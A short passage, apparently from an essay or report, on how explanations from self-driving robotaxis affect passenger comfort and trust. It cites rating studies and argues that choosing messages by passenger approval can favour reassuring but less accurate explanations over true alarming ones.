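A robotaxi passenger cannot look at the logs or take the wheel, but an explanation can still affect how comfortable they feel and whether they ride again. The ratings that Kaufman and colleagues collected suggest that obvious errors in explanations greatly reduce both. Even when the explanations were accurate, viewers chose to take control in 63% of cases.

More detailed explanations are not clearly better. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) notes that a specific explanation can reveal small perception errors, such as mistaking a van for a bus, that a passenger might prefer not to know about. It found no significant overall effect of specific explanations on how safe passengers felt, although they did feel less safe with one specific version than with another.

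None of this is evidence that explanations make passengers safer, and passenger ratings can favour the wrong message. In the cyclist tests, "stopping for the cyclist" would have matched what passengers saw and reassured them. A company that chose its messages by passenger ratings would probably prefer it to "Emergency brake activated because the planned path would have hit the cyclist", which would have been true but alarming. The second message would do the most good if it went straight to an engineer who could take the car off the road.
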